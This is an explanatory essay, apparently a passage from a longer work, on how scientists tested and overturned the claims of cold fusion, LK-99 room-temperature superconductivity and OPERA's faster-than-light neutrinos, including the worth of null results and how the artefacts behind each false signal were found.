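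A few laboratories did report excess heat. According to the AIP report, two groups at Texas A&M measured 10–25% more energy coming out of their cells than going in, and Robert Huggins and his students at Stanford University also found an excess. All three groups saw it with heavy water but not with ordinary water, which made their results harder to dismiss than the original. One of the Texas groups, Appleby, Kim and colleagues, described its evidence as convincing in *Anomalous Calorimetric Results During Long-Term Evolution of Deuterium on Palladium*, but noted that the effect was small compared with earlier reports. Members of the US Department of Energy panel visited Utah, Texas A&M and other laboratories that had reported positive results. They gave plenty of notice, but according to Morrison nobody could show them a working cell.

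Physicists at Georgia Tech announced that they had detected neutrons, then retracted the claim because they found that their detector gave false readings when its temperature changed.

By June 1990 Morrison had counted 97 published experimental papers on cold fusion, of which 33 were positive, 63 negative and one undecided. Morrison, an open sceptic, estimated that about 80% of experiments were never published in a journal and that most of those were negative.

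### Making LK-99

The group at India's National Physical Laboratory suspected a problem with the ingredients of its first sample, which had sat motionless on a magnet, because the copper phosphide had contained leftover copper. For the second attempt, reported in *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (Kumar, Karn and colleagues, 2023), the group used fresh phosphorus and made copper phosphide with no detectable leftover copper. The final product had the X-ray pattern of lead apatite, with less copper sulphide than earlier samples. Its crystal structure had a volume 0.18% smaller than that of pure lead apatite, which the group took as a sign that copper atoms had replaced some of the larger lead atoms. The sample still did not levitate. It repelled magnetic fields weakly, as many ordinary materials do, and had a high electrical resistance.

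Zhiqi Liu's group at Beihang University in Beijing made LK-99 and found that it was a semiconductor. Its resistivity at room temperature was around 10,000 ohm-centimetres, billions of times higher than copper's.

In *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*, Timokhin, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the University of Manchester report that the molten lead compounds cracked their quartz tubes and corroded the alumina crucibles they tried next. They switched to a copper crucible, then added a copper lid and some argon gas to stop material evaporating. The product had the X-ray peaks of LK-99 but varied a great deal from place to place, with small islands of metallic copper. None of the samples levitated or had zero resistance. A few tiny grains moved when a magnet passed underneath, but these grains contained iron.

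The Prague group shared its attempt with the public in real time. In the Physics World podcast *LK-99*, Colman discussed the difficulties of repeating someone else's research and why the group had not been able to reproduce the superconductivity.

Thakur and colleagues, at the Technical University of Dresden, made the most systematic attempt to follow the recipe and improve on it. They tried the Korean route and six others. Three of the seven, all starting from lanarkite or lead sulphate, gave a material with the right X-ray pattern, but none of it levitated. They also checked whether the crystals contained copper, which almost none of the other groups had done. They found none, or only a trace. Most of the copper was on the surface as copper sulphide.

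Most groups had used the X-ray pattern to confirm that they had made LK-99, but lead apatite without copper has nearly the same pattern, so some of them may never have tested lead apatite with copper inside it. Thakur and colleagues pointed out that the same was true of the Korean team, who had also inferred the copper from a slight shrinkage of the crystal and had published no analysis of its elements. The null results are therefore much better evidence that the Korean recipe doesn't produce a superconductor than that no copper-doped lead apatite could be one.

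Two groups reported partial successes. One interpreted its measurements at about 100 kelvin as zero resistance, though this was far below the claimed 400 kelvin. Timokhin and colleagues replied that noise would have hidden any resistance below a hundred-thousandth of an ohm, so the sample could have been an ordinary metal. The other group showed flakes tilting away from a magnet, but gave no measurement of how magnetic they were.

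Within three weeks of the first LK-99 preprints, more than three dozen follow-up papers had appeared. Most were theoretical, and only about ten reported experiments. None reproduced superconductivity at room temperature.

### What a null result is worth

A null result can rule out only effects large enough for the experiment to detect. Physicists at the University of Rochester, for example, ran a palladium cell for five days and reported a limit of one neutron count a second in the *Baltimore Cold Fusion Sessions Abstracts*. This limit was 40,000 times below the rate Fleischmann and Pons had claimed for a similar cell, so it was strong evidence against their claim. But the experiment could not have detected the roughly 0.06 neutrons a second that Jones's cells had emitted.

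For heat, the claimed effect was much closer to the smallest one that could be detected. *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates* (Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues, 1989) describes an MIT experiment that ran two matching cells for about 200 hours, one with heavy water and one with ordinary water. An electric heater kept each cell at a constant temperature, so any heat from the palladium would have reduced the power the heater needed. The group could detect a change of 40 milliwatts. Fleischmann and Pons had reported 79 milliwatts for a similar rod and current. The MIT group could therefore have detected the claimed effect, but would have missed one less than half as strong.

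They would also have missed it if their palladium happened to be a piece that did not work. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who takes cold fusion seriously, recalls that in 1989 Fleischmann and Pons put the share of their cathodes (the palladium rods) that produced excess heat at 10–20%. Suppose the true figure is 15% and the calorimeter never misses a working cathode. If the effect is real, a single cathode still has an 85% chance of showing nothing. If the effect is not real, it is certain to show nothing, leaving aside false alarms. One null result therefore multiplies the odds that the effect is real by

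0.85 ÷ 1 = 0.85.

Someone who started out thinking that cold fusion had a 50% chance of being real should still give it 46%.

Each further null result multiplies the odds by 0.85 again, so after *n* cathodes the factor is 0.85ⁿ. To bring it down to 0.01 takes

*n* = ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.85 ≈ 28.3,

which means 29 cathodes. If only 10% of cathodes work, it takes 44, and if 20% do, it takes 21. A less sensitive calorimeter raises the number further. If it would notice only half of the working cathodes, each null result multiplies the odds by 0.925, and it takes 60.

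The 29 cathodes also have to be independent of one another. If a cathode's success depends on how the supplier made the metal, 29 pieces cut from one rod may all fail together, and testing them is hardly better than testing one. Caltech learned more by testing a mixture of wire, rods and cast palladium from several sources than it would have from the same number of identical cells.

Hagelstein complained that MIT had tested just one cathode. The main run did have only one heavy-water cell, but in the first weeks after the announcement the group had also run several cells with a cruder calorimeter. That calorimeter could detect 0.3 watts, and the Utah figures implied at least 1.1 watts. MIT's results still came from far fewer than 29 independent cathodes.

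Norman Ramsey, a physicist who co-chaired the Department of Energy's cold fusion panel, insisted that its final report begin by acknowledging how hard it was to disprove the claims by experiment. Even the strongest supporters of cold fusion agreed that the experiments did not work consistently, so they could attribute any null result to a cell that had failed for unknown reasons. Yet a single valid success, however short, would be revolutionary.

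Counting papers does not solve the problem. In Morrison's list of published results, 6 papers reported excess heat and 21 reported none. If each paper had reported a test of one cathode, and 15% of cathodes really produced excess heat, about four of the 27 papers should have been positive. The count alone therefore fits a real but unreliable effect quite well.

The kind of calorimeter each laboratory used is more revealing. In the simplest cells the gases escape, and the experimenter relies on a calibration to work out how much heat the cell produced. Holding the cell at a constant temperature makes the measurement more reliable, and the best design also turns the gases back into water inside a closed cell. Morrison sorted 22 laboratories by method, including some that had not published in journals.

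| Type of cell | Laboratories reporting excess heat | Laboratories reporting none |
|---|---|---|
| Open, temperature free to change | 8 | 7 |
| Held at constant temperature | 0 | 5 |
| Closed, held at constant temperature | 0 | 2 |

If heat had been equally likely to appear in every type of cell, there would have been about a 2% chance that all eight laboratories that reported it were among the 15 with the simplest type. The figure is rough because the laboratories tested different numbers of cathodes, but it suggests that the heat had more to do with the method of measurement than the palladium. The two laboratories with closed cells could have detected an excess of 3% or less, which is below the 10–25% that Texas A&M had reported.

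The positive neutron results show a similar pattern. The claimed rates ranged from 0.04 to 40,000 neutrons a second, a factor of a million. Yet in all six cases where Morrison knew the raw counts, the signal was only three to five times the detector's background. If the sources had differed so much in strength, at least some should have stood out far more clearly.

### The dispute over what counts as a replication

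Messinger, Metzler and Price argue that most of the 1989 experiments were not replications. In their view, a replication requires a complete and reliable description of the original work, closely matched materials, methods and measuring systems, and no unintended departures from the original. Almost nobody could meet these conditions between March and October 1989, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail. Messinger and colleagues accept that many of the tests may have been careful experiments, but they object that scientists called them failed replications and treated them as evidence that the effect did not exist.

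Michael McKubre, an electrochemist and long-time cold fusion researcher, wrote in 2008 that only one group had ever tried to copy the original experiment exactly. A team led by Lonchampt reported in 1996 that it had succeeded. It measured excess heat of up to 5% below 70 °C, about 10% between 70 and 99 °C, and up to 150% when the cell boiled, and estimated its maximum error at 1% of the input power.

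The early testers may have put too little deuterium into their palladium. At a conference in December 1993, American and Japanese groups reported that excess heat appeared only when the palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom, a level that is hard to reach. The MIT group had measured about 0.75 in its main cathode. If the threshold is real, that cell could not have produced excess heat, and its null result is very weak evidence against cold fusion.

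How closely a replication must copy the original experiment depends on which details matter, and nobody knows this in advance when the effect isn't understood. Messinger and colleagues are right that this uncertainty weakens many of the null results, particularly those from the first few weeks, when people were using the wrong liquid. But it weakens the positive results just as much. The chemists at Texas A&M and Stanford were working from the same incomplete description, so excess heat from an improvised cell is no better as evidence about Fleischmann and Pons's claim than a null result from one.

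The objection also does not apply to every test. Harwell had Fleischmann's help, and Salamon's group used Pons's own cells in Pons's own laboratory. Harwell is the stronger counterexample, because Williams's team there looked for heat as well as radiation. Salamon's detectors could rule out ordinary fusion, but not a process that made heat without emitting neutrons or gamma rays.

Fleischmann and Pons had also presented the experiment as easy. When Morrison asked Fleischmann in early April whether there was a secret to it, Fleischmann laughed and said there was not. The testers of 1989 were checking the claim that a simple table-top cell produces large amounts of heat, and their results were good evidence against it. The claim that heat appears only above a certain loading came later and needed its own tests. One successful copy seven years after the announcement is not much support for it,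 especially as the largest excess came from boiling cells, where small mistakes about how much water leaves as steam or droplets can matter a great deal. Philip Ball, a science writer who also stresses how much the early testers had to guess, writes in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that laboratories rarely saw the excess heat, and never consistently.

### Using the same clocks and different ones

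With OPERA, the most exact repetition was the least useful. In the original measurement, each pulse of protons from CERN lasted thousands of nanoseconds. Nobody could tell which part of a pulse had produced a given neutrino, so the collaboration compared the arrival times of thousands of neutrinos with the shape of the pulses. Critics could reasonably suspect that this statistical step had produced the 60-nanosecond discrepancy.

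For two weeks from 21 October 2011, CERN sent bunches of protons only about 3 nanoseconds long, 524 nanoseconds apart, so that OPERA's physicists could match each neutrino to its bunch and time it individually. The neutrinos again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the statistical analysis as the cause, but not the clocks and cables, because the signals had gone through the same timing chain as before.

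A similar experiment in the United States, MINOS, had already timed neutrinos over 735 km and found them faster than light by 5.1 ± 2.9 parts in 100,000. OPERA's excess was 2.4 parts in 100,000. The MINOS result was less than two standard deviations from the speed of light and was also compatible with OPERA's, so it neither confirmed nor ruled out OPERA's finding.

ICARUS timed its seven neutrinos during the same short-bunch run as OPERA. According to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012), the two experiments shared the beam, the record of when protons left CERN and the satellite link between the clocks at the two laboratories. The ICARUS team itself calibrated the 8 km of optical fibre that carries the time signal underground, in December 2011. It also had its own electronics to record the flash of light that a neutrino collision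 makes in liquid argon.

Three of the seven neutrinos had collided inside the detector, and four had hit the rock in front of it and produced muons that entered the detector. At the speed of light, the trip to ICARUS should take 2,439,098 nanoseconds. On average, the neutrinos arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than that, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0. The combined error is about 10 nanoseconds, so ICARUS would have clearly detected the 58-nanosecond lead that OPERA had published.

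Seven neutrinos were enough because each one gave a precise measurement on its own. Their times differed from one another by only about 10 nanoseconds. Recording thousands more would have reduced the statistical error but not the systematic error, which was already larger.

The disagreement also helped locate the fault. A mistake in the satellite link or in CERN's record of the protons would have shifted both experiments' results. Since ICARUS measured the neutrinos travelling at light speed, the 60 nanoseconds had to come mainly from something the two experiments did not share, most likely OPERA's own part of the timing chain. By then OPERA had already found two faults there.

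CERN ran short bunches again from 10 to 24 May 2012, this time only 100 nanoseconds apart, to deliver more neutrinos. OPERA's physicists had improved their timing and monitored the fibre delay and the master clock's frequency, both of which had distorted the 2011 measurements. They recorded 104 neutrino events and timed them with two separate parts of the detector. Adam and colleagues reported that the neutrinos arrived 0.6 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 0.4 and a systematic error of 3.0. Antineutrinos, which make up a small part of the beam, arrived 1.7 nanoseconds early. Both differences were within the errors. The result limits any excess over light speed to 2.3 parts in a million, about a tenth of what OPERA had first reported.

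The other three experiments at Gran Sasso, ICARUS, Borexino and LVD, also measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light in the May run. All four experiments still depended on the same beam and on clocks at CERN, so an error there could have shifted all their results. But a shared error could have hidden a real lead of 60 nanoseconds only by cancelling it almost exactly.

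## Finding what produced the false signal

Until someone explains the original signal, supporters of a claim can answer every null result by saying that the other laboratory did something wrong. They can no longer do this once someone finds the artefact that produced the signal.

After a signal, the odds that a claim is true are

odds before × (chance of the signal if the claim is true ÷ chance of the signal if it is false).

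Suppose a physicist puts the odds that a claim is true at one in a million, then sees a signal that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds rise to one in a thousand. If only 15% of attempts to reproduce a real effect would succeed, as in the cold fusion example, it takes 43 independent null results to bring the odds back down to one in a million. Finding an artefact that would have produced the signal anyway can lower the odds as much in one step, because the signal is then about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and the factor of a thousand shrinks to about one.

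To confirm that a suspected fault produced the false signal, investigators need to show that the fault was there when the first team took its data, that it produces a signal of the right size and direction, and that the signal disappears without it.

### A loose cable and a fast clock

OPERA's underground clock got its time from a GPS receiver on the surface. Every millisecond, a pulse of light travelled down 8.3 km of optical fibre, and electronics at the bottom turned it into an electrical signal for the detector's master clock. The trip took about 41,000 nanoseconds, and the physicists had to add this delay to every timestamp. Underestimating the delay by only 0.15% would make the neutrinos seem to arrive 60 nanoseconds too early.

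In July 2006, the team measured the delay in the main fibre. They sent a pulse down the main fibre and a second fibre at the same time and recorded the difference between the arrival times, *t*₁ − *t*₂. They then sent a pulse down the main fibre and back up the second one, which took *t*₁ + *t*₂. Adding the two results and halving gives *t*₁, the delay. In June 2007 they got the same answer by carrying a caesium clock underground. According to Adam and colleagues, the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer when the team measured it again in December 2011.

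| Measurement | Fibre delay (ns) | Scatter of the readings (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40,995.5 ± 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 2011, before reconnection | 41,068.6 ± 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 2011, after reconnection | 40,994.1 ± 0.3 | 3.2 |

The search for the cause lasted until mid-February 2012. The fibre's connector was not screwed in properly at the master clock, so less light was getting through. When a pulse of light arrives, the voltage in the receiving electronics climbs gradually, and the clock registers the pulse only once the voltage crosses a fixed threshold. With less light, the voltage climbs more slowly and crosses the threshold later. The team could change the delay and reproduce the extra time by adjusting the connectors.

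The physicists had therefore added 73 nanoseconds too little to every arrival time, which made the neutrinos look early by more than the published lead of 58 nanoseconds. Correcting for the cable alone would have shown the neutrinos arriving about 15 nanoseconds later than light.

A second fault had been hiding part of the first. The master clock synchronised with the surface only once every 0.6 seconds and relied on its own oscillator in between. When the team fed test pulses into the detector exactly a millisecond apart, the electronics recorded a gap 0.124 nanoseconds too long. The oscillator was running fast by 0.124 parts in a million, so by the end of each cycle the clock had gained

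0.6 seconds × 124 nanoseconds per second ≈ 74 nanoseconds.

This made neutrinos look late by an amount that depended on when in the cycle they arrived. The published and corrected results imply that the average apparent delay was about 20 nanoseconds.

Applying both corrections to the existing data removed the anomaly. The neutrinos from 2009 to 2011 had a corrected lead over light of 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8. The short-bunch run of autumn 2011, which had also shown a lead of about 60 nanoseconds, now showed a lag of 1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds.

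### Dating the fault with muons

Finding a loose connector in December 2011 did not prove that it had been loose in 2009. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012), Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues worked out when the clock had shifted, without using neutrinos or anything at CERN.

Physicists compared OPERA's records with those of the Large Volume Detector (LVD), which uses 1,000 tonnes of liquid to detect neutrinos from exploding stars and sits in another hall of the Gran Sasso Laboratory. They planned to look for cosmic-ray showers wide enough to send separate muons through both detectors at once, but instead found single muons that had crossed OPERA and then LVD, about 160 metres further on. Cosmic-ray muons normally reach an underground laboratory from above, but the mountain is thinner in the direction of the city of Teramo, and about one muon every four days came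 through horizontally. The detectors recorded 306 usable ones between mid-2007 and March 2012.

A muon traveling at nearly the speed of light needs about 540 nanoseconds to cover that distance. The recorded difference was larger because each detector had its own delays, but these were fixed and so did not affect comparisons between years. All the muons took about the same time, so if the average difference changed from one year to the next, one of the clocks had shifted.

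| Period | Muons | LVD time minus OPERA time (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

LVD has three sections, each with its own clock, and these clocks had stayed synchronized, so the shift was in OPERA. Agafonova and colleagues found that it lasted from August 2008 to December 2011 and measured it at 73 ± 9 nanoseconds, the same figure the cable measurement had given.

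The date when the shift began is less certain than its size. The muons from May to August 2008 gave an intermediate value, and leaving them out would raise the shift to about 92 nanoseconds, roughly two standard errors above the cable's 73. This uncertainty hardly affects the neutrino speed measurement, because OPERA recorded all the neutrinos used in it from 2009 onwards, when the shift was constant. The muons also confirmed the oscillator fault, giving a clock drift of 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second within each cycle, compared with 124 in the direct test.

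### A temperature that a chemist recognised

Lee and Kim's team had reported that the resistivity of LK-99 fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 ohm-centimetres as it cooled through 104.8 °C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who had worked on copper sulphide since 2011, told Garisto that he recognised this temperature, which is close to the 104 °C at which copper sulphide changes its structure.

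*Superionic phase transition of copper(I) sulfide* (Jain, 2023), published on 9 August, explained how this change could look like superconductivity. Below 104 °C, the copper ions in copper sulphide have fixed places among the sulphur ions. Above that temperature, they move through the rigid sulphur framework almost like a liquid. If the material has not been exposed to oxygen, its resistance falls on heating, because the moving ions carry current. LK-99's resistance rose on heating, so copper sulphide at first seemed to be the wrong explanation.

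Exposure to air leaves copper sulphide a few per cent short of copper. Each missing copper atom can create a hole, a gap among the electrons that moves through the crystal and carries current, so air-exposed copper sulphide conducts well at room temperature. Above 104 °C, the copper ions become disordered and impede the holes, and the resistance jumps. Jain matched LK-99's resistance curve to a 1951 curve for copper sulphide, in which the resistance changes a hundredfold. The Korean team had mentioned that the quartz tube around its samples broke, which would have let air in.

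Lee and Kim's published reaction left out the copper sulphide. In *Solving the LK-99 puzzle*, Jain pointed out that it was unbalanced, with different numbers of atoms on the two sides, and proposed this version:

5 lanarkite + 6 copper phosphide → 1 LK-99 + 5 copper sulphide + 1 lead + 7 copper.

Only one in 18 copper atoms ends up in LK-99. The by-products differ slightly from those in Thakur and colleagues' equation, but both equations predict a lot of copper sulphide, and the Korean team's own X-ray pattern showed it was there.

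Copper sulphide could also explain two subtler signs. The Korean team had found a peak in LK-99's heat capacity near 100 °C, like those seen in superconductors, but a similar peak had been measured in copper sulphide in 1987. The team had also found that a strong enough current made the resistance jump, as happens when a current destroys superconductivity. Jain suggested that the current was heating the sample past 104 °C, which would explain why a warmer sample needed less current. But a magnetic field also made the resistance jump, and Jain conceded that copper sulphide does not fully explain this.

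### Adding and removing the copper sulphide

Jain's argument depended on a match between curves from different materials, which Jain accepted might be a coincidence. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already tested the same idea in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* by measuring a pellet of commercial copper sulphide powder. As the pellet cooled from 385.6 to 381.5 kelvin, about 110 °C, its resistivity fell from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres, a factor of more than 2,000.

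They then made two batches of LK-99, heating the lanarkite in air for one and in a vacuum for the other. One batch contained about 5% copper sulphide and the other about 70%. The resistivity of the 70% batch dropped sharply at around 370 kelvin (97 °C), much as the Korean team had described, but not to zero. The resistivity of the 5% batch rose near the same temperature, which Jain attributed to copper sulphide that had not been exposed to air.

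The drop also came at a different temperature on cooling than on warming, with a gap of 13 degrees in the pure copper sulphide. Such a gap, called hysteresis, is typical of a change in crystal structure, just as water can cool below its freezing point before it turns to ice. The onset of superconductivity normally has no such gap. Zhu and colleagues recommended that Lee's team measure its own samples while cooling and while warming, which would have easily distinguished the two explanations.

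The group's institute, IOP CAS (2023), said the biggest puzzle had been where the drop came from and why it appeared in only a few samples. Copper sulphide explains both. How much of it forms and how much air it is exposed to depend on details of the preparation, so some laboratories could follow the recipe and see no drop.

The next step was to make LK-99 without the impurity. In *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, Puphal, Akbar and colleagues (2023) did this at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart by using no sulphur. They pressed lead oxide, copper oxide and a phosphate into rods, then used lamps to melt a narrow zone between two rods. Crystals formed as the zone moved along. They were transparent and purple-brown, with a resistance of several million ohms, and their magnetic response showed no sign of superconductivity between 2 and 800 kelvin.

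These crystals also addressed a weakness in the earlier null results, since many laboratories might have tested lead apatite with no copper inside it. X-ray measurements showed copper on the lead sites, on average in about the proportion Lee and Kim had specified. The copper was unevenly spread, so the crystals do not rule out every possible arrangement of it.

Another approach was to purify the original kind of sample. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) describes washing copper sulphide out of LK-99. The remaining material was a semiconductor that weakly repelled magnetic fields.

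The most complete comparison came from the University of Houston in November. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* covers two samples with copper sulphide, one without it, and pure copper sulphide. One of the impure samples and the pure copper sulphide both reproduced the resistance drop, the magnetic change near 380 kelvin and the jump in resistance under a strong current. The sample without copper sulphide showed none of these effects, and its resistivity was above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, trillions of times higher than the Korean team had measured. A thermometer attached to the impure sample confirmed that it heated up when the current made its resistance jump.

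One of the Korean measurements needed a different explanation. The reported repulsion of magnetic fields was stronger than a perfect superconductor's. The Houston group concluded that this figure could not be right, because a perfect superconductor already expels the whole field. Natelson observed that the two Korean papers showed the same magnetic data on different scales, which also suggests a mistake in the numbers.

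No outside group measured the Korean team's original samples. Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University, told Garisto that the only further confirmation would be for Lee and Kim's team to share them. The case that an impurity produced the signal therefore relies on copies, whereas OPERA's physicists found the faults in their original apparatus. The case is still strong because the original samples contained the impurity, which produces the reported drop at very nearly the reported temperature.

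Copper sulphides have since explained other odd signals. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) traced low-temperature magnetic anomalies mainly to covellite, which has one copper atom per sulphur atom instead of two. It used a pellet of commercial covellite for comparison.

### Why the flake stood up

Ferromagnetism, not copper sulphide, explained the video of LK-99 rising off a magnet. Guo, Li and Jia (2023) reported this in *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples*. At Peking University, they made LK-99 by the Korean recipe and brought a strong magnet up underneath the pieces. The large ones did not move. A few small ones shook, and one or two thin flakes stood up with one edge still on the surface.

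They measured one of these flakes. In a very weak magnetic field, it seemed to repel the field slightly, as the Korean samples had. In fields as strong as those near the magnet's surface, it was weakly ferromagnetic, meaning it behaved like iron but less strongly. A thin piece of ferromagnetic material tends to turn its long side along the field, as iron filings do around a bar magnet. The field points upwards above the pole of a magnet, so the magnet tilts the flake up, without lifting it, until the flake's weight balances the turning force.

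If this is right, the magnet should attract the flake. Guo and colleagues moved the magnet beneath a sheet of waxed paper, and the flake followed in small jumps, still standing on its edge. According to Garisto, Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist working in finance, made a similar point by gluing iron filings to a pellet of compressed graphite shavings and filming it behaving just like the Korean sample.

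*Ferromagnetic and insulating behavior in both half magnetic levitation and non-levitation LK-99* (2023) also attributed half-levitation to ferromagnetism, using other samples that were insulators and stayed ferromagnetic at 400 kelvin. The half-levitating pieces in *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023) were probably ferromagnetic too, but the analysis showed that a material that repels magnetic fields can also half-levitate. Half-levitation is therefore poor evidence for superconductivity even when ferromagnetism is not the cause.

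The explanation for the half-levitation is less complete than the one for the resistance, because Guo and colleagues could not identify the ferromagnetic ingredient. The Stuttgart crystals were slightly ferromagnetic, possibly because copper atoms had clustered together, but not enough to half-levitate. Puphal and colleagues also could not rule out tiny traces of iron.

### The heat that nobody fully explained

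Critics of cold fusion also found mistakes, but could not trace all the reported heat to any single one. Fleischmann and Pons had calculated the heat from the temperature difference between their cell and the water bath around it. This works only if the thermometer reading represents the whole cell. If nobody stirs the liquid, some parts get hotter than others, and a thermometer in a hot spot makes the cell seem to produce more heat than it does. According to the AIP report, Nathan Lewis told the Baltimore meeting that this was one way his group at Caltech could have been misled. Walter Meyerhof of Stanford also concluded, from a mathematical model of a cell, that a thermometer in a hot spot would lead to an overestimate of the heat.

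Fleischmann and Pons had relied on bubbles of deuterium gas to mix the liquid. In their longer paper, Fleischmann and colleagues argued that a simple cell of this kind could measure heat accurately if researchers fitted a mathematical model of the calorimeter to the data. Lewis had shown how a cell could give misleading results, but not that the Utah cells had done so.

Lewis's objection to the voltage was more specific. Fleischmann and Pons calculated their output in three ways, each as a percentage of the break-even point, where power out equals power in. Only one gave results well above 100%. Lewis found that this one assumed a cell voltage of 0.5 volts and thought the true figure was about six times higher. Since the electrical power going into a cell is the voltage times the current, the same current at 3 volts would deliver six times the power, and a result of 300% would shrink to about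 50%.

This was a serious objection to the highest percentages, but it did not account for the heat itself. A cell can give off more heat than expected without reaching break-even on that scale, and the temperature readings did not depend on the assumed voltage. A wrong voltage or a badly placed thermometer also could not explain the melted palladium rod that the pair reported finding one morning.

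The gamma-ray evidence also had problems. Neutron capture in water should produce a peak at 2.22 MeV. The MIT physicists Ron Parker, Richard Petrasso and their colleagues had measured a real one for comparison, and found that the Utah peak had the wrong intensity and shape. One possible source of confusion was naturally occurring bismuth-214, which forms as radon decays. It emits gamma rays of 2.204 MeV, which the type of detector used in Utah could not easily distinguish from 2.22 MeV. The standard check is to look for another bismuth-214 line at 1.764 MeV, which should be about three times stronger.

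The peak's energy also changed between 2.2 and 2.5 MeV, possibly more than once and without a clear explanation, according to New Energy Times' *On the Allegations of Fraud Against Pons and Fleischmann*. The difference matters because 2.45 MeV is the energy of the fusion neutrons, not of the gamma rays that water emits after capturing them. Marvin Hawkins, the graduate student on the Utah team, replied that the MIT group had relied on a televised spectrum that the Utah laboratory had not made. New Energy Times follows cold fusion closely and is more sympathetic to it than most physicists are, but its account here is unfavourable to Fleischmann and Pons.

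Even a complete explanation of the gamma rays would not have accounted for the heat or the tritium, another supposed sign of fusion, because each was measured with a different instrument. Lewis warned that the flashes of light used to count tritium are easy to confuse with light from chemical reactions.

The heat was hard to explain partly because the reports differed so much. If a cell takes in 10 watts and its calibration has drifted by 3%, the experimenter will measure 0.3 watts of excess heat that does not exist. Errors of this size could account for a small excess, but not for the fourfold output announced in Utah. The 10–25% reported at Texas A&M would need a larger drift or a second mistake. Poor stirring alone would not explain why the groups at Texas A&M and Stanford saw an excess only with heavy water, since it should affect a cell with ordinary water too.

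The bigger obstacle was that cold fusion's excess heat did not appear reliably. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to arrive early in every year of data, and LK-99's resistance drop came back whenever a sample contained enough of the right copper sulphide, so investigators could change one thing at a time and see whether the signal went away. The same test for cold fusion required a cell that was producing excess heat, so that someone could stir it or move the thermometer and see whether the excess vanished. The Department of Energy panel could not find a working cell to examine, and the groups at Caltech and Harwell never had excess heat in their own cells to explain.

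Critics could therefore show that the evidence for nuclear reactions was bad and that much of the reported heat came from cells that were easy to misread. But each positive report might have had a different cause, and nobody investigated them all. Supporters could accept that some measurements were wrong and still believe the rest, and a small group of them continued the experiments.

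## How separate results became a verdict, and whether it came too soon

By the end of 1989 most physicists had given up on cold fusion, although nobody could explain all of the reported heat. No single experiment had decided the matter. Each scientist had heard about some of the results, often second-hand, and had to judge what they showed together.

### News by newspaper and fax

The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal broke the Utah story on 23 March, the day of the press conference. That evening the newsreader Dan Rather called it "a remarkable breakthrough" on American television. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, scientists spent the next few weeks trading scraps of information by telephone, computer and fax, taken from newspapers and a copy of the paper that Fleischmann and Pons had sent to an electrochemistry journal. At MIT, a team of nearly 40 people started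 each day by "reviewing the rumors".

Fleischmann and Pons had originally agreed with Steven Jones, their rival at Brigham Young, that both groups would post their papers to *Nature* from Salt Lake City airport on 24 March. On 23 March, Jones learned that Fleischmann and Pons had already submitted theirs, and he considered the agreement broken. *Nature* published Jones's paper in April. When its editor, John Maddox, asked Fleischmann and Pons for more details, they said they were too busy and withdrew their paper.

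Lewenstein (1995), in *From Fax to Facts*, used cold fusion to argue that scientists communicate through many interacting media at once. People often imagine instead that specialists settle a question among themselves before journalists explain the answer to everyone else. In 1989 a chemist could read about the experiment in a newspaper, build a cell from the description and announce the result to the same newspaper. This made it easy to count evidence more than once, because someone who heard about the same positive result from a colleague, a fax and the evening news could conclude that three laboratories had confirmed the claim.

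Politicians were also in a hurry. On 26 April Fleischmann and Pons appeared before a committee of the US House of Representatives, where the president of the University of Utah, Chase Peterson, suggested that Congress contribute $25–40 million towards a $100 million cold fusion institute. President George H. W. Bush wanted an expert briefing, which the nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg gave. Seaborg admitted that he was baffled and recommended forming a committee.

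### One meeting in Baltimore and another in Washington

On 1 May physicists at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore heard the theoretical objections, the null results and the criticisms of the heat measurements in one session. David Goodstein, a physicist and vice provost at Caltech, wrote in 1994 that this session ended cold fusion "for all practical purposes", five weeks after it began. He thought only two of the many talks really counted, those by Steven Koonin and Nathan Lewis, both also from Caltech.

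Messinger and colleagues think Goodstein gave Caltech too much credit, because scientists kept debating the claim for months. In October the National Science Foundation and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, held a closed workshop in Washington for sceptics and supporters. Lewis spoke there and promised to describe the chemistry without taking a stand. The physicist Edward Teller argued for continuing the research as pure science and thought it far too early to discuss practical uses.

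The Washington workshop ended very differently from the Baltimore session. Anderson reported in *Clandestine NSF Panel Warms To Cold Fusion* that its panel believed the effects were real and that artefacts and human error could not explain them. One of the two chairs was John Appleby of Texas A&M, whose group had reported excess heat. Much of the evidence was the same as in Baltimore, so the choice of who assessed it mattered a great deal.

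### Nature's editorials

On 27 April 1989, Maddox published an editorial titled "What to say about cold fusion". It complained that Fleischmann and Pons had left out essential details and control experiments, called "robust scepticism" the only wise view, and judged the Utah result most likely an artefact. Pons told the Associated Press that *Nature* had sunk to "sensationalism of the worst type".

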